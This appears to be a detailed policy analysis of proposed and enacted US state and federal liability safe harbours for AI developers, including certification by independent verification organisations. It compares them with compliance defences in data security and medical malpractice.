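The bill offered other ways to get the same protection. A developer with a similar protocol could agree to be bound by the safety requirements of the EU's code of practice, or sign an agreement that let a federal agency test its models, though it did not have to pass any test. A developer could also qualify by complying with another state's substantially similar framework. A developer that obeyed California's SB 53 or signed the EU code might therefore have gained an immunity in Illinois that neither California nor the EU offers.

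The threshold produces a strange result when a developer carelessly omits a cheap safeguard and a terrorist uses its model to make a pathogen. The victims' families can sue the developer for negligence if the attack kills 99 people and injures nobody else, but not if it kills 100.

OpenAI testified for the bill, and Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on bills to increase developers' liability, objected that developers would get near-total protection for meeting a very weak requirement. Anat Lior, another law professor, said that liability for highly dangerous activities does not usually depend on the defendant's state of mind.

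In May OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor". It said it had backed SB 3444 to promote harmonised national standards and had been silent on the immunity. That explanation is hard to accept, since the immunity was the bill's central provision and its sponsor had called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI", as Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reports. OpenAI instead endorsed SB 315, the mandate that Illinois later enacted. Senators extended SB 3444's deadline three times and returned it to the Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

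### Presumptions in the product liability bills

Four other state bills would create both a new right to sue and a rebuttable presumption that the product was not defective. Two are near-identical Illinois bills, SB 3502 (*Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act*, 2026) and SB 3590 (*Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act*, 2026). The others are Maryland's HB 712 (*Civil Actions*, 2026) and Vermont's H 792 (*An act relating to liability standards for developers and deployers*, 2026).

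To qualify for the presumption, a developer must document its testing and auditing, disclose foreseeable risks and reduce them "to the extent possible". Illinois and Vermont also require a data sheet that the attorney general can request. Deployers can qualify for their own presumption by having a suitable risk management policy.

These presumptions add little, because a claimant alleging a design defect must already prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care, knew or should have known of the danger, and had a workable alternative design. Their conditions are also strict. For example, a developer that never tested its health assistant on questions from kidney patients would struggle to show that it had reduced foreseeable risks to the extent possible.

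All four bills preserve existing product liability claims, and the presumption applies only to claims under the new law. The woman with kidney disease could therefore avoid the presumption by suing under ordinary product liability law. In Maryland, however, a claimant whose own carelessness contributed to her injury generally cannot win an ordinary negligence case, while HB 712 would only reduce her damages. A patient who had ignored a warning might therefore choose to sue under HB 712 despite the presumption.

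The Illinois bills appear to contain two drafting errors. They grant the developer's presumption "if and only if that *deployer*" did the testing, so a developer might not qualify. They also join their three grounds of liability (design, warnings and warranty) with "and", where Vermont's text uses "or". Read literally, the Illinois wording would require a claimant to prove all three.

Maryland's bill drew objections from both trial lawyers and business. The Maryland Association for Justice's *2026 Written Testimony* (2026), from the state's trial lawyers, supported the new claim but asked legislators to delete the presumption. It argued that manufacturers traditionally have to prove that a product was not unreasonably dangerous. That overstates the usual rule, since claimants in most states must prove the defect. The association's better argument is that the presumption depends on "best practices"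 and not on whether the product was safe. The Maryland Chamber of Commerce's *House Bill 712* (2026) opposed the bill as "sweeping and unprecedented" even with the presumption, so the Chamber evidently did not think the presumption made up for the extra lawsuits.

### Washington HB 2157 and the RISE Act

The Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 2157* (2026) combined a mandate with a safe harbour. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems. If a deployer's risk programme followed the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001, the court would have presumed that the programme met the bill's "related requirements". The court would also have presumed that a deployer that met all the requirements had taken reasonable care. Following the AI RMF would not have excused a deployer from other duties, such as telling people that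 they were dealing with an AI system.

For developers, the bill referred to *systems* that conform to these documents. That wording is awkward because both are process standards, so a firm with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would still have had to explain how one of its products could conform.

Washington's HB 2157 would have let individuals sue for a court order and legal fees, but not for damages. A firm would have had an affirmative defence if it discovered and cured the violation within 45 days, gave notice with evidence, and otherwise complied. An amendment in the Washington State Legislature's *SHB 2157* (2026) would have presumed that firms following NIST's AI Risk Management Framework complied with the whole law, but the House never considered the amendment. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, opposed the bill over its vague definitions, its costs and the private right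 to sue. The bill died in the House, according to LegiScan's *WA HB2157* (2026).

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2081* (2025), would make an AI developer immune from civil claims over errors that its product makes when a "learned professional", such as a doctor, uses it to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a model card describing the training data, test results, limitations and safeguards, and a model specification, which broadly sets out how the model should behave. It would also have to give professionals clear documentation of known failures. It could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing.

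The immunity would override state law, except in cases of recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud. A developer would have 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a significant new way for the product to fail. If it missed that deadline, it would lose immunity for later harm that the delay caused.

Suppose a doctor, not the patient, had asked the health assistant for the dose. The developer could be immune even if its model card showed 30 serious errors per 1,000 answers about kidney patients. The patient could sue the doctor, who should have read the card. That arrangement is reasonable if the doctor could have spotted the danger. But if a careful doctor would have missed the error, the patient might have nobody to sue. The bill would not protect the developer when patients use the assistant on their own.

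### The eight measures compared

| Measure | What earns protection | Who is protected | Claims covered | Main limits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas HB 149 | Discovering a violation by a listed route; a framework matters only for internal review | Any defendant under the act | Attorney general's actions | Ordinary private claims remain | In force since January 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Publishing a protocol and report, and following the protocol before release | Frontier developers | All liability for critical harms | Intentional or reckless harm | Returned to committee, May 2026 |
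| Illinois SB 3502 and SB 3590 | Documented testing, risk reduction, disclosure and a data sheet; or a deployer's risk policy | Deployers as written; probably meant to include developers | Product liability claims under the act | Rebuttable; most existing claims remain | Introduced February 2026 |
| Maryland HB 712 | Documented testing, risk reduction and disclosure; or a deployer's risk policy | Developers and deployers | Private claims under the act | Rebuttable; existing claims remain | No action listed after a February 2026 hearing |
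| Vermont H 792 | As in Maryland, plus a data sheet for developers | Developers and deployers | Product liability claims under the act | Rebuttable; existing claims remain | No action listed after referral to committee in January 2026 |
| Washington HB 2157 | Conformity with the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems | Civil actions under the act | Rebuttable; covers only related requirements | Died in the House, 2026 |
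| RISE Act | Publishing and updating a model card, specification and documentation | Developers | Civil claims over errors in professional use | Recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud, harmful delay in updating | Introduced June 2025 |

### Drafting choices that make a shield strong or weak

Texas, Washington and the Illinois product bills all name the latest version of a NIST document, so NIST could change who qualifies by revising it, just as it could have changed Colorado's original duty. Adding "another recognised framework" gives firms more flexibility but less certainty, because none of these measures specifies who decides which frameworks are recognised. A public list would solve this, like the list of harmonised standards the EU publishes in its Official Journal.

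Maryland and Vermont refer only to "industry best practices". That lets the industry influence its own legal standard, which is the danger Learned Hand saw in relying on custom. It also gives firms little certainty, because each side will bring its own expert to say what the best practices are.

The bills also differ on whether a firm must follow its risk policy or only adopt one. Maryland's bill protects a deployer that "implemented and adhered to" its policy, while Vermont's and Illinois's require the deployer to have "designed and implemented" one. Suppose a clinic's policy says that a doctor must review every dose the assistant suggests, and one day nobody does. The clinic would probably lose the presumption in Maryland but would have an argument for keeping it in the other two states. None of the bills sets a maximum error rate for the product.

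How a firm proves compliance affects when a case ends. Under SB 3444 and the RISE Act, much of the proof is a published document, so a judge might dismiss a suit early. A claimant may find it very hard to show recklessness without the firm's internal records. A presumption that depends on the quality of testing usually leaves more to decide at trial. California's SB 813 proposed a third way to prove compliance, certification by an outside body.

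An exclusion for recklessness keeps firms liable in the worst cases, but it can also discourage them from looking for problems. Recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk. A firm might lose its immunity if it released its assistant after tests revealed 30 serious errors per 1,000 answers for kidney patients, while a firm that never tested on kidney patients could say it did not know about the errors. The RISE Act has a similar weakness, because the 30-day deadline for a new failure starts when the developer discovers it. Legislators could reduce the problem by requiring specific tests, or by denying immunity to firms that should have known of the danger.

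Such an exclusion also would not have stopped the $100m firm in the economic example from dropping its extra care, because following a published standard is rarely reckless.

### Arguments for a conditional shield

Supporters' best argument is that a safe harbour makes liability clearer. According to the RISE Act's findings, for example, uncertainty about liability slows the responsible use of AI in professional services. But the clearest of these proposals are clear because they require so little of developers. A judge can easily check whether a developer published a model card, whereas deciding whether it reduced every foreseeable risk "to the extent possible" is almost as hard as deciding whether it was negligent.

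A liability shield can also encourage firms to adopt a standard without inspectors or fines, but only if it gives them protection they lacked and gets them to do something new. The Texas act mostly fails the first condition because firms face little liability under it. SB 3444 would have failed the second for the largest developers. California already required them to publish safety frameworks and model reports, so Illinois would have given up its residents' claims in exchange for documents that were mostly public already.

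Flexibility is a better argument for Texas's approach. A firm can choose its framework, change it as methods improve, or follow none and rely on ordinary law. This flexibility suits a 20-person company with a low-risk product. The argument is weaker for a frontier developer, because its decision not to follow a framework affects people who had no say in it.

### The cost to victims

The main objection is that a liability shield leaves victims to bear their own losses. This applies fully to SB 3444, which blocked negligence claims and created no compensation fund. It hardly applies in Texas, where private claims continue, and applies only partly to the presumptions, which a claimant can rebut or avoid.

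SB 3444's threshold of $1bn in damage was low enough that a large developer could pay victims in full. According to Transformer, Anthropic was raising money at a valuation of $900bn in May 2026. A developer worth that much could pay for $1bn of damage many times over, and the threat of having to do so gives it a reason to be careful. A defender of the bill could reply that no company can pay for a true catastrophe, so victims would lose little if liability were removed. That may be right for a pandemic, but a firm's inability to pay would not justify removing liability and putting nothing in its place.

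Critics also object that these laws protect developers for producing paperwork. That is largely true of SB 3444, since families harmed by a biological attack could not have used a transparency report to protect themselves. The objection applies less to the RISE Act, which requires a model card at least as rigorous as those of the developer's peers, because a professional can use the card to decide whether to trust the product. Granting immunity in exchange for publishing information is more reasonable when the people who read it can protect those at risk.

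### The federal dispute and the opposite design

The Trump administration has rejected an outright exemption from liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that the "best way to guarantee safety" was to hold AI creators "liable for what they build and generate" (Bracken, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, September 15, 2026). A week later, *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) quoted a similar message to the companies: "We cannot absolve you of responsibility".

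Bessent's first claim is too strong when a company could not pay for the harm. It is also unclear from the remarks what the administration would think of a rebuttable presumption.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes almost the reverse of SB 3444. Its model bill would make frontier developers strictly liable if their models cause at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1bn of property damage or significant disruption to critical infrastructure. The harm could come from a single event or accumulate over any 12 months, so many small accidents could together reach a threshold. Victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect, and a developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model "acted on its own".

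All frontier developers in the chain would be jointly liable, but deployers and users would be exempt. Developers could not use contracts to shift the cost to smaller firms. A developer that released its model's weights, the numbers that let others run and modify it, would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes involving any copy or modified version.

Under this design, a documented standard is useful only if it prevents accidents, which fully resolves the complaint about paperwork. But the institute's summary of the bill lists no duty to carry insurance, so the threat of liability is still limited to what the developer owns. A developer might also withhold a valuable model because it could owe billions even after taking every sensible precaution. For harms that large, strict liability seems better as an addition to a mandate than as a replacement for one.

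The model bill would rarely help an individual injured patient. Illinois HB 5044, which EPIC supported in testimony in May 2026, is aimed at such cases. It would classify chatbots as products and let courts hold providers strictly liable for harm their chatbots cause. The firm behind the health assistant could then have to pay for the wrong dose even if it showed that it had followed every part of the AI RMF.

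## Legal protection earned through independent certification

Under most bills that offer a defence, the firm puts together its own safety file, and a court decides years later whether the file is good enough. In a certification scheme, a private body with a government licence checks the firm in advance, and the firm's legal protection depends on its certificate. This could fix the worst weakness in the health assistant's file, which is that the firm chose its own limit of one serious dosing error per 1,000 answers. A certifier could set a lower limit and require thousands of test questions from kidney patients. But it might also set weak requirements to compete for clients.

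### Ball's proposal

Ball published a detailed version of this idea in 2025, while he was a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes it. In his proposal, a legislature creates a government commission, which licenses several private bodies with the necessary expertise and independence from the industry. Each body writes its own safety and security standards. A frontier developer can apply to one of these bodies for a certificate, or stay out and face any lawsuits without the legal protection a certificate provides. The body audits the developers it certifies once a year and can withdraw a certificate if a developer stops complying. The commission audits the private bodies and can revoke the licence of one that negligently ignores violations.

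In return, nobody can sue a certified developer in tort over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. The developer loses this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. A certified developer also stays liable under civil rights and consumer protection statutes, and for harm from its own use of a model. Ball gives the example of a model escaping its developer's secure environment. A certificate would therefore not have protected OpenAI from tort claims over the attack on Hugging Face.

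The woman with kidney disease would keep her claim too, because asking about a dose is not misuse. A hospital would lose its claim if a criminal used a certified chatbot to write the software that locked its records, even if the developer's ordinary carelessness had made this easy. If a clinic carelessly uses a general-purpose model to calculate doses, the developer will call that misuse, but Ball's outline doesn't settle whether it is.

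Ball justifies the protection by comparing AI to the telephone and electricity networks. Fraud victims can't sue the phone company, and he thinks intelligence has so many uses that no developer could pay for every misuse of it. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a phone company cannot easily refuse fraudulent calls, while an AI developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests and can monitor how customers use it. Ball himself lists monitoring among the tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility. His scheme relies on the certifier instead of the courts to make sure the developer carries out those tasks.

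He also notes that victims get only about half of the money awarded in tort cases, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal programme that compensates vaccine injuries. But his proposal has no compensation fund. The hospital could sue only the criminal, who may be abroad or penniless.

### One lawsuit under each version of SB 813

California's SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, started from the same idea but offered much wider protection. Suppose the woman sues in California, and a private body had certified the health assistant after tests that included hardly any kidney patients.

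The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyses the bill's March 2025 text, under which the attorney general would designate private certifiers. A certificate would be an affirmative defence to any claim for personal injury or property damage, except one for intentional misconduct. The firm would only have to prove that the assistant was certified at the time of the injury. The woman would lose even if she proved that the firm had been reckless, and she would also lose a strict product liability claim. A clinic that supplied the assistant would have the same defence.

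In May 2025, the committee persuaded McNerney to weaken the protection to a rebuttable presumption. Under the new text, given in the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a court would presume that the developer of a certified product had used reasonable care unless the claimant offered "admissible evidence the court finds contrary to the presumption".

That is a low bar, and the presumption would probably disappear if the woman produced the firm's own error figures for kidney patients. She would then have to prove carelessness, as she would without the bill. One amendment had replaced nearly complete protection with a very weak presumption, which did not cover the clinic and would not have mattered in a strict liability claim.

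The bill stayed in the Appropriations Committee until January 2026. By then it included a new state commission and called the certifiers independent verification organisations (IVOs). The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists no protection from lawsuits among the bill's provisions, so ordinary law would have governed the woman's case. The Senate passed the bill by 31 votes to 7.

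Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The act drops the commission and gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs. In lawsuits over harm from a defendant's development, modification or use of AI, an audit performed in accordance with a standard identified under the act "is relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

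The jury in the woman's case could therefore hear about the audit and still find the firm careless for leaving out kidney patients. The new clause changes little in a negligence claim, because California judges could already admit such evidence. It may help the firm more in a strict liability claim. The California Supreme Court held in *Kim v. Toyota* (2018) that evidence of industry practice is admissible in strict liability claims for some purposes but not others, and the clause gives the firm a better argument for showing the jury its audit.

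The clause makes the *fact* of an audit relevant, whatever the result, so the woman could use a bad audit against the firm. It doesn't require a designated IVO to have carried out the audit, and the act does not explain which standards count as "identified". When the agency writes its criteria, it must identify and consider existing standards, including those of AI developers, so a firm might argue that an audit against its own published practices qualifies. Under another clause, which protects firms that stay out, the act creates no liability solely for failing to comply with a standard.

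### Who opposed the shield

The California Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill's most thorough critic, described a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. Under the March 2025 text, the pedestrian's family could not sue the company or the developer. The committee added that deployers would have a reason not to look for dangers, because their misconduct could not be intentional if they didn't know about them.

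Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents lawyers who sue on behalf of injured people, argued that a shield was unnecessary. It said that a firm that meets a certifier's good standards can already tell the jury so, and that victims should not lose their claims because a certifier set poor ones. The signed act adopts almost exactly this position.

The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Tech Equity wrote that an armed AI drone could accidentally shoot down a passenger plane and its developer would owe nothing. They preferred that the state regulate AI developers like the makers of other dangerous products.

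Trade associations for the firms that stood to benefit also opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill did not define terms such as "heightened care" and that the attorney general's office lacked technical expertise. It also objected that the bill kept industry out of the certifying bodies, although this independence would have made their certificates believable. TechNet, which represents technology companies, wanted California to rely on established bodies such as ISO.

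The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), dated July 2026, after the shield had been removed, does not list the consumer groups and trial lawyers as opponents. TechNet still opposed the bill, and the Chamber wanted amendments. The shield had turned groups that speak for victims against the bill without winning the support of the industry's main associations.

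### Ohio's much stronger presumption

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* also creates a "rebuttable presumption", but it is far harder to rebut than California's. If a licensed IVO has verified an AI product, the court presumes that the defendant, whether developer or deployer, is not liable at all. To rebut this, the claimant needs clear and convincing evidence that the defendant committed one of several listed wrongs and that this caused the injury. The wrongs include recklessness, misleading the IVO, hiding newly identified risks from it and ignoring a correction that it ordered, but not ordinary carelessness.

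Suppose an IVO verified the health assistant for dosing errors but never asked about kidney disease. If the firm had found that the assistant had a high error rate for kidney patients and hadn't told the IVO, the woman might win, but she would also have to show that telling the IVO would have prevented her injury. If the firm had never checked, she would probably lose, however careless that was. The Ohio presumption is in effect an immunity with exceptions. Like the bills that exclude only recklessness, it can discourage firms from looking for problems that the IVO doesn't require them to test for.

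In other ways Ohio's drafters were more careful than California's. The presumption covers only the risks that the IVO checked, so a cybersecurity certificate would not affect a dosing claim. To get a licence, an IVO must also propose an acceptable level for each risk, with measurable targets, whereas the AI RMF leaves each firm to choose that level for itself.

A House committee held three hearings on the bill in March 2026, and the witness list in the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* (2026) includes no opponents. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce testified in favour, as did Gillian Hadfield, whose work with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark on competing private regulators inspired Ball. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission expects the bill to affect very few civil cases in the near term. If so, few victims would lose their claims because of the presumption, but firms would also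 have little reason to pay for verification.

### Virginia, Connecticut and the FRONTIER Act

Other legislatures have taken up IVOs without following Ohio's approach to lawsuits. Virginia passed a law to study the idea, but the law does not protect anyone from lawsuits. Connecticut's SB 5 sets up a pilot programme, according to TechNet's letter on the California bill. The letter does not mention any legal protection for the programme's participants.

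In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft in June 2026 that would have required large frontier developers to hire a licensed IVO twice a year. IAPP's *A View from DC* reports that the draft gave the IVOs a liability shield. This shield has a different purpose from the others, because a small verifier might refuse to approve a model that could do billions of dollars of damage if victims could sue the verifier afterwards. But the protection also removes one of the verifier's reasons to be thorough.

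The two sponsors introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. According to King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, it would license IVOs to judge whether each very large developer's safety framework would adequately reduce catastrophic risk if followed. The bill itself sets no technical standards. Fathom praises it for licensing competing verifiers and letting the government revoke their licences, but doesn't list protection from lawsuits for developers among its features. The bill doesn't need to offer developers that protection to get them to take part, because assessment is compulsory.

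ARI objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the July text would override state safeguards and give whistleblowers no way to report violations. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the July bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

### A cap on the model of nuclear power

A legislature could also let victims sue certified firms but cap the total they can recover. The usual model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs nuclear accidents in the United States. The operator of a large reactor site has to buy about $500m of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator contributes up to roughly $160m for each of its reactors, which brings the total to about $16bn. Operators are not liable beyond that amount, and Congress decides whether to pay victims more. After a serious accident, operators also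 give up certain defences, including the argument that they were not negligent.

Certified AI developers would carry insurance and promise to help compensate victims if any certified developer had an accident. Victims of a $5bn disaster could then claim against a fund even if the responsible developer went bankrupt. No other certification proposal offers this. Each developer would also have a reason to care how safe its rivals were.

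Unlike a voluntary AI scheme, Price-Anderson adds its cap to a strict mandate, because nuclear operators cannot run a reactor without a federal licence. The United States also has more than 90 reactors to share the cost, but only a handful of frontier AI developers. If five of them each promised $1bn, the pool would cover at most $5bn. The cap also has to be high, since a low one would give large firms the same reason to take less care as a safe harbour does.

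Ball suggests a variation in which the full safe harbour would apply only to smaller harms, such as property damage below $500m, with a rebuttable presumption or no protection above that. This keeps the pressure on developers to prevent disasters, but it leaves the victims of smaller misuse with nothing and does not ensure that anyone can pay the victims of larger misuse. It is nearly the opposite of Price-Anderson, which compensates the victims of small accidents in full. Ball also notes that a neutral party would have to estimate the damage before a suit could start.

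### Expertise and speed

Supporters' best argument is that private bodies can hire specialists and change their tests faster than a government agency can. Europe's standards bodies missed their deadline by more than a year, which shows why speed matters. Under Ohio's bill, an IVO could adopt a new test as soon as it notified the attorney general in writing. If attackers found a way around a test in March, its replacement could be in use in April.

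The same rule would let an IVO loosen a test immediately. The attorney general would have six months to reject the change, and firms that passed the easier test might have legal protection in the meantime. A better rule would let stricter tests take effect at once but require approval before looser ones do.

The government still needs its own expertise to judge which private certifiers are any good. The March 2025 version of SB 813 gave that job to the attorney general but did not allow the office to modify a certifier's plan. It also required the office to designate at least one certifier, even if, as critics pointed out, no applicant deserved it. The Chamber later objected that no seven commissioners could understand AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field. That is fair, but it applies to any body that oversees all of AI. Ohio's option of licensing an IVO for a single risk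 or market seems the most practical answer.

The proposals also differ in what a certificate covers. Ball would certify the whole developer, because developers now update their models almost weekly and a certificate for one version soon goes out of date. California's 2025 amendments limited certificates to specific models and applications. For a lawsuit over a wrong dose, California's approach is better, since a certificate for the firm might provide no information about the assistant that gave the answer. But that approach works only if the certifier specifies which updates require a new test.

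### Competition to be lenient

The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned of a "race to the bottom", because certifiers that compete for clients have a reason to lower their standards. Ball answers that if the commission revokes a certifier's licence, all of its clients lose their protection, even those that did nothing wrong, so developers would avoid a certifier known for leniency.

The threat of revocation gives clients a reason to leave a lenient certifier only if their expected loss exceeds what they save by staying. Suppose a lenient certifier saves each client $3m a year compared with a strict one. Each client has a 2% chance per year of causing a major harm, after which the commission always revokes the certifier's licence, which costs every client its protection and $20m. With five clients, the chance of revocation is about 10% a year, so each expects to lose $1.9m and stays.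 With ten clients, the chance is about 18% and the expected loss is $3.7m, so they should leave.

Ball's rule therefore works best when many developers use the same lenient certifier, which is the situation he worries about. But frontier AI has few developers, so the five-client case is more realistic. The commission would also find it hardest to punish a certifier that covered most of the industry. If the commission revoked the licence only half the time, each of the ten clients would expect to lose about $1.8m and would stay with the certifier.

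Ohio's bill goes further by requiring the attorney general to revoke an IVO's licence if a verified product causes a material harm of the kind the IVO was supposed to prevent. Under this rule, even good IVOs would eventually lose their licences. An IVO with 200 verified products, each with a 1% chance of causing such a harm in a year, would have an 87% chance of losing its licence within the year. The attorney general would probably rely on an exception that lets an IVO fix the problem first if the public interest requires it.

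Revocation also comes too late to help the first victims. Under both Ohio's bill and the original SB 813, protection depends on whether the product held a valid certificate when the injury happened. The people whose injuries exposed a bad certifier would therefore still face the liability shield.

Certifiers are more likely to be lenient when the firms they assess pay them, as critics of website privacy seals have also argued. The signed version of SB 813 lets an IVO charge the firm it assesses market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. This stops a firm from paying extra for a pass, but an IVO that fails a client may still lose next year's contract. Illinois has the same problem with its compulsory audits. Anthropic has proposed government or pooled funding for evaluators, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A state could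 also assign an IVO to each firm, which would end the competition for clients but also much of the experimentation that Ball wants from competing certifiers.

### Why firms would join without a shield

TechNet complained in January 2026 that SB 813 "lacks clear incentives", and the signed act has the same problem. The act does not require any firm to hire an IVO, although *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) refers to California's "new audit requirements". A firm that does hire one gets a report that either side can use in court.

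Some firms will want a certificate anyway. Ball thinks it could matter more to developers than a fine would, because they need the trust of corporate customers. That is plausible if the health assistant's maker sells to hospitals, which can demand a certificate before signing a contract, but much less so if it sells directly to patients, most of whom will never have heard of IVOs.

Mandates create demand more reliably. As of July 2026, California had not enacted a law requiring independent AI audits. Industry groups had objected to one earlier proposal partly because the profession barely existed and had no agreed standards. SB 813 and its companion, AB 1405, which sets up a state register of AI auditors, weaken that objection. In 2024 Anthropic wanted to develop outside testing gradually, but by June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for compulsory tests and a power to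 block unsafe models.

Certification began as a way to earn a safe harbour and is becoming a way to enforce mandates. Developers may still look for the most lenient verifier when verification is compulsory, but a verifier's mistake does less damage if the law does not limit lawsuits. The woman with kidney disease could then show the jury what the verifier missed, which would usually not be enough for her to win under Ohio's bill.

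## What happened when other fields offered a compliance defence

The AI safe harbours are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on safety. American states and courts have offered similar protection in other fields since the 1990s, but researchers have done the least work on the laws that most resemble the AI bills.

### Data security

Ohio passed the first of these laws in 2018. A firm sued by victims after hackers steal their personal data from it has an affirmative defence if it can prove that it had a suitable written cybersecurity programme. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Safe harbor requirements*, the firm must maintain and comply with the programme, which qualifies if it "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework. These frameworks include NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and, for hospitals, federal health privacy rules, according to the Goering Center's *Ohio's new data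 protection act* (2019).

Ohio's law is very close to what several AI bills propose. The Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary, adaptable guide, like the AI RMF. Ohio's drafters also dealt with two problems that recur in the AI bills. A firm has a year to catch up after a framework changes, and the programme it needs depends on its size, its resources and how sensitive its data is. The Ohio State Bar Association presents the law as a way to improve security without "one-size-fits-all requirements".

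Locke Lord's *Safe Harbor Ports* (2021) explains that the defence covers only tort claims that a firm failed to take reasonable security measures. Suppose hackers steal 50,000 patient records from an Ohio clinic that followed NIST's framework. The patients lose their negligence claim, but they may still be able to sue for breach of contract if the clinic promised to keep their records private. Lawyers usually include several kinds of claim in a data breach suit, so the defence probably narrows suits more often than it ends them.

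Utah and Connecticut passed similar laws in 2021. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, Utah also protects a firm that designs its own "reasonable security program", and the firm need only "reasonably" comply with it. Connecticut's law blocks only punitive damages. Risk & Insurance's *Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Laws Expand Across Six States, Offering Legal Protection* (2025) adds Iowa, Oregon and Tennessee. It describes all six laws as protection from punitive damages, but Ohio's defence defeats the whole tort claim. Texas passed SB 2610 in 2025 for businesses with fewer than 250 employees. It too blocks only punitive damages, and it requires little more of the smallest firms than password rules and staff training.

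Eight years after Ohio's law, nobody appears to have published a count of how often firms plead the defence, or a study of whether these laws reduced breaches or raised spending on security. In *As States Offer Data Breach ‘Safe Harbors,' Not All Companies Are Receptive* (Hudgins, 2021), lawyers said some firms might ignore the offer because compliance was too burdensome. There are other reasons to expect a modest effect. A firm has to produce evidence that it conformed to the framework, so a judge can rarely dismiss a case on this ground at the start, and most suits that survive the early stages settle. The defence may lower those settlements, but settlement figures would not show by how much.

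Other states instead require "reasonable" cybersecurity, for example from manufacturers of internet-connected devices (Shackelford, Boustead and Makridis, 2023). Researchers could compare states that have mandates directly with those that have safe harbours, but the study would be difficult. A national retailer runs one security programme for all its customers, so its record in Ohio is weak evidence of the effect of Ohio's law.

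### Guidelines for doctors in Maine and Oregon

Maine tried a defence with much more specific standards. Under a 1990 law, doctors in four specialties chose 19 clinical guidelines, and the state licensing board adopted them as regulations. One guideline set out when an emergency patient needs neck X-rays. Doctors often ordered them for every crash victim because they feared a lawsuit, although a conscious patient with no neck pain or nerve symptoms almost never has a fracture. A participating doctor who followed the guideline and skipped the X-rays would have an affirmative defence if the patient later sued.

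The law favoured doctors, because a patient could not use a doctor's departure from a guideline as evidence unless the doctor raised the guideline first. Enrolment was high as a result, ranging from 90% of the state's anaesthesiologists to more than 97% of eligible radiologists, according to *Maine shields physicians from malpractice charges*. But enrolling required very little of a doctor, so these figures do not show that anyone practised differently.

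The rules took effect in January 1992, and over the next eight years no doctor used the defence in court. The legislature let the project expire. Whether the project reduced unnecessary tests is unknown. *Maine Practice Guidelines* (1995), by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, found too little data to tell, partly because the state's main malpractice insurer kept its claims in six incompatible systems.

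The simplest explanation is that the guidelines covered too little. A supporter of the project later guessed that they covered only 1% to 2% of medical practice in the state. Defence lawyers also distrusted the law. They did not want to be the first to test it on appeal, and they thought jurors would prefer a thoughtful doctor to one who seemed to follow a checklist. Since lawyers and insurers decide how to defend a case, a doctor who wanted to use the defence might not have been able to. Trail and Allen's *Government Created Medical Practice Guidelines* lists Florida and Minnesota as states that created similar defences.

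In 2014, Kachalia and colleagues reviewed Oregon malpractice claims that had closed between 2002 and 2009 to estimate how often a broader safe harbour for following guidelines would have changed the result. It would have helped the doctor in only 1% of claims, according to Becker's ASC Review's *Medical Malpractice Safe Harbor Better for Patient Safety Than Physician Liability*. Healthcare Dive reports three claims out of 970, or about 0.3%. The two reports evidently use different totals, but the effect is tiny in both.

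A safe harbour changes the result of a malpractice claim only if a guideline covers the treatment, the doctor followed it and the doctor would otherwise have had to pay. Suppose, using invented figures, that guidelines cover 30% of claims, the doctor complied in 20% of those, and one in six of the complying doctors still had to pay. A safe harbour would then change the result in 1% of all claims. Most doctors who follow a good guideline either do not injure the patient or would win without a safe harbour.

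The researchers thought the larger benefit might be to patient safety, and titled their paper *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety* (abstract reprinted in Allen, 2014). That benefit depends on doctors following guidelines more often once they have protection, and a review of old claims cannot show whether they would. EMRA, an association of emergency medicine residents, cites a projection from an Oregon pilot study that a safe harbour would cut liability costs by more than 5%. Since so few claims would have ended differently, a saving of that size would have to come mainly from preventing injuries or from a handful of very expensive claims.

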